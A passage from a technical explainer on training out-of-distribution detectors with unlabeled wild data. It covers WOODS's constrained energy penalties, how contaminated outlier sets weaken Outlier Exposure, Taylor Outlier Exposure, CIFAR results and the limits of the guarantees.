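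Garg and colleagues then use the estimate in training. Before each epoch, they rank the unlabeled inputs by the network's predicted probability that each is positive, drop the top 1 − π fraction, and train on the rest as negatives. The training loss then no longer rewards a flexible network for memorising unlabeled positives as negatives.

### Training a neural network on wild data

Katz-Samuels and colleagues adapted the reduction to neural networks that must also classify. Their method, WOODS, looks for the network that accepts the fewest wild inputs while rejecting at most a share α of the clean inputs and keeping classification error on them at or below τ.

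For training, WOODS replaces each count of errors with a smooth penalty based on the energy E. Inputs that look like outliers have higher energy. The penalty for a wild input is 1/(1 + e^(wE)), where w is a learned steepness. With w = 1, this penalty is 0.95 at an energy of −3 and 0.05 at an energy of 3. The penalty for a clean input is 1/(1 + e^(−wE)), which swaps these two values.

For any input, the two penalties add up to 1. Averages of the penalties therefore satisfy the same identity as the error rates:

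wild penalty = (1 − π)(1 − clean penalty) + π · (outlier penalty).

When the clean penalty is at its limit, lowering the wild penalty lowers the outlier penalty, which is not true of every loss. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same factor of 1/π for two classes, using Rademacher complexity instead of the VC dimension. They acknowledge that this complexity is often uninformative for deep networks. They expect weight decay, the classification task and a small learning rate to restrict the network in practice, but don't prove it.

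A clean input that the network wrongly rejects has a penalty of at least 0.5, so limiting the average penalty to 0.05 limits the false-alarm rate to 10%. In the experiments, the researchers also let the average exceed its limit by up to 0.05, which raises the maximum false-alarm rate to 20%. For the reported results, they reset the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

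The builder chooses the limits, and WOODS uses the augmented Lagrangian method to find the penalty weights that enforce them. If the network exceeds a limit by u, training adds v·u + (β/2)u² to the loss. After each epoch, v changes in proportion to u, and β grows by a factor of 1.1 or 1.5 if the excess is still above the tolerance. Training starts from an already trained classifier, and τ is twice that classifier's loss.

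Outlier exposure (OE) can also train on wild data by treating all of it as outliers, but the training examples then conflict. A clean photograph of a truck should get a confident "truck", while a similar photograph in the wild data should get uniform probabilities. A fixed weight on the outlier loss sets the balance between the two. WOODS has a similar conflict because it is also trained to reject every wild input, but its limits protect performance on the clean data. Its penalty is also nearly flat for inputs with very low energy, so a truck in the wild data that the network clearly recognises has little effect on training. In a 2022 test with π = 0.1, OE reduced a CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy from 76.0% to 71.7%, while WOODS reduced it to 74.8%.

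### Training outliers that contain in-distribution data

The same analysis applies to a set of training outliers that someone has cleaned imperfectly, like the web images in which ATOM's developers found near-copies of CIFAR photographs. If only a share π of the set consists of real outliers, a binary discriminator trained on it ranks inputs by

(1 − π) + π · p_aux(x)/p_in(x),

which is the same ranking as with a clean set. Its outputs are much closer together, though. In the Gaussian example with π = 0.1 and equal weights, contamination changes the optimal output from 0.88 to 0.52 at x = 0, and from 0.22 to 0.44 at x = 1.645. The gap shrinks from 0.66 to 0.08, so a network trained on a limited sample can more easily get the order wrong.

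Even with unlimited data, training on unlabeled data can change how OE ranks inputs, because its score also depends on how certain the classifier is of the class. The earlier inputs A and B have p(in|x) of 0.9 and 0.6 and top class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. With ten classes and clean training outliers, OE scores them 0.55 and 0.52 and correctly rejects B first. With unlabeled data at π = 0.1, p(in|x) becomes 0.52 for A and 0.51 for B, and the scores become 0.36 and 0.46. OE now rejects A first, although the likelihood ratio is six times as high at B.

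In theory, contamination should not change which class Outlier Exposure ranks highest, because the formula only pulls every class probability towards 1/K. The loss of accuracy in the 2022 test must therefore come from finite data and imperfect training.

Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, trace the problem with contaminated outlier sets to the OE penalty, the average of −log f_k over the classes. This penalty is largest when the classifier is confident, and it is most confident on inputs that are mostly in-distribution, so the images that should not be in the outlier set have the most influence on training. For example, a teapot that already gets fairly even probabilities has a small penalty, while a truck that was included by mistake and gets a probability of 0.999 for "truck" has a large one.

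Their method, TaylorOE, replaces −log f with the first t terms of its series around f = 1:

(1 − f) + (1 − f)²/2 + … + (1 − f)^t/t.

(The paper prints factorials in the denominators, which would give a different function. The experiments probably used the correct series, since the results depend on t even when t is large.) Cutting off the series multiplies the push on each class by 1 − (1 − f)^t. For t = 30, the teapot, with probability 0.05, keeps 79% of its push, while the truck, with probability 0.0001, keeps 0.3% and hardly affects training.

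The table gives the 2024 results as average FPR95 over six sets of test outliers. The experiments used half of the CIFAR training images as the clean sample and the other half as contamination, with web photographs as the real outliers. All rows use the energy score.

| In-distribution data | Method | π = 1 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 4.3% | 6.6% | 16.8% | 28.1% |
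| CIFAR-10 | TaylorOE | 4.3% | 5.2% | 8.7% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | OE | 50.1% | 57.8% | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TaylorOE | 41.5% | 42.8% | 50.9% | 61.3% |

A classifier trained without outliers had an FPR95 of 33.4% on CIFAR-10 and 74.7% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, OE did worse than this baseline when 90% or more of the training outliers were actually in-distribution. WOODS performed between the other two methods at every contaminated setting except π = 0.75 on CIFAR-10, where it was slightly better than both.

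Part of the decline may come from having fewer real outliers. Each batch held 128 images from the contaminated set, so at π = 0.1 only about 13 were real outliers. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of contamination. Fukuda and Aizawa don't report classification accuracy, so it is unclear whether TaylorOE also protects the classifier.

Contamination also undermines methods that look for difficult outliers, because the images that seem most difficult in a contaminated set are often in-distribution. DivOE, for example, alters images to make the network more confident about them. Adding it to OE on CIFAR-100 at π = 0.5 raised the FPR95 from 54.6% to 56.9%.

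Both groups tuned their methods on known outliers, which a builder with only wild data doesn't have. The reduction suggests an alternative, which is to set each candidate detector to the same false-alarm rate on held-out clean data and choose the one that rejects the most held-out wild data. This requires no labels and no estimate of π. With 10,000 wild inputs and π = 0.1, the sampling error in the rejected share is about 0.3 percentage points, which corresponds to 3 points of detection rate, so the comparison can reveal only fairly large differences between detectors.

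### Which outliers the guarantee covers

The reduction finds the best detector for the mix of outliers in the wild data, so rare kinds of outlier have little effect on the result. If π = 0.1 and one outlier in fifty is a pickup, 10,000 wild photographs contain about 20 pickups. A detector that accepts all pickups as normal loses at most 2 percentage points of overall detection rate, which is less than the sampling error in the comparison above.

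The derivation also requires the ordinary part of the wild data to have the same distribution as the clean sample. This was true in the experiments with WOODS and TaylorOE, because both parts came from CIFAR. Photographs that people take of their own trucks would differ from CIFAR photographs in camera, framing and compression. A classifier trained to separate the two samples could learn those differences and reject the trucks. Those trucks are outliers by the definition used here, but the builder probably wants the classifier to accept them. The builder could avoid this problem by having people check some of the submitted photographs and using those as the clean sample.

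The theorem provides no guarantee for kinds of outliers that appear only after training. Where neither sample has inputs, the output again depends on how the network extrapolates. Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect WOODS to keep some ability to detect outliers there, because the energy score detects some even without training on any. They expect less from a variant that learns to reject with a separate small network, whose decisions would be guesses without training outliers. WOODS's ability to detect new kinds of outliers is still limited. With π = 0.1, a CIFAR-100 detector trained with WOODS accepted 0.5% of house numbers when the wild data contained house numbers, and 72% when its outliers were other web photographs and training was half as long.
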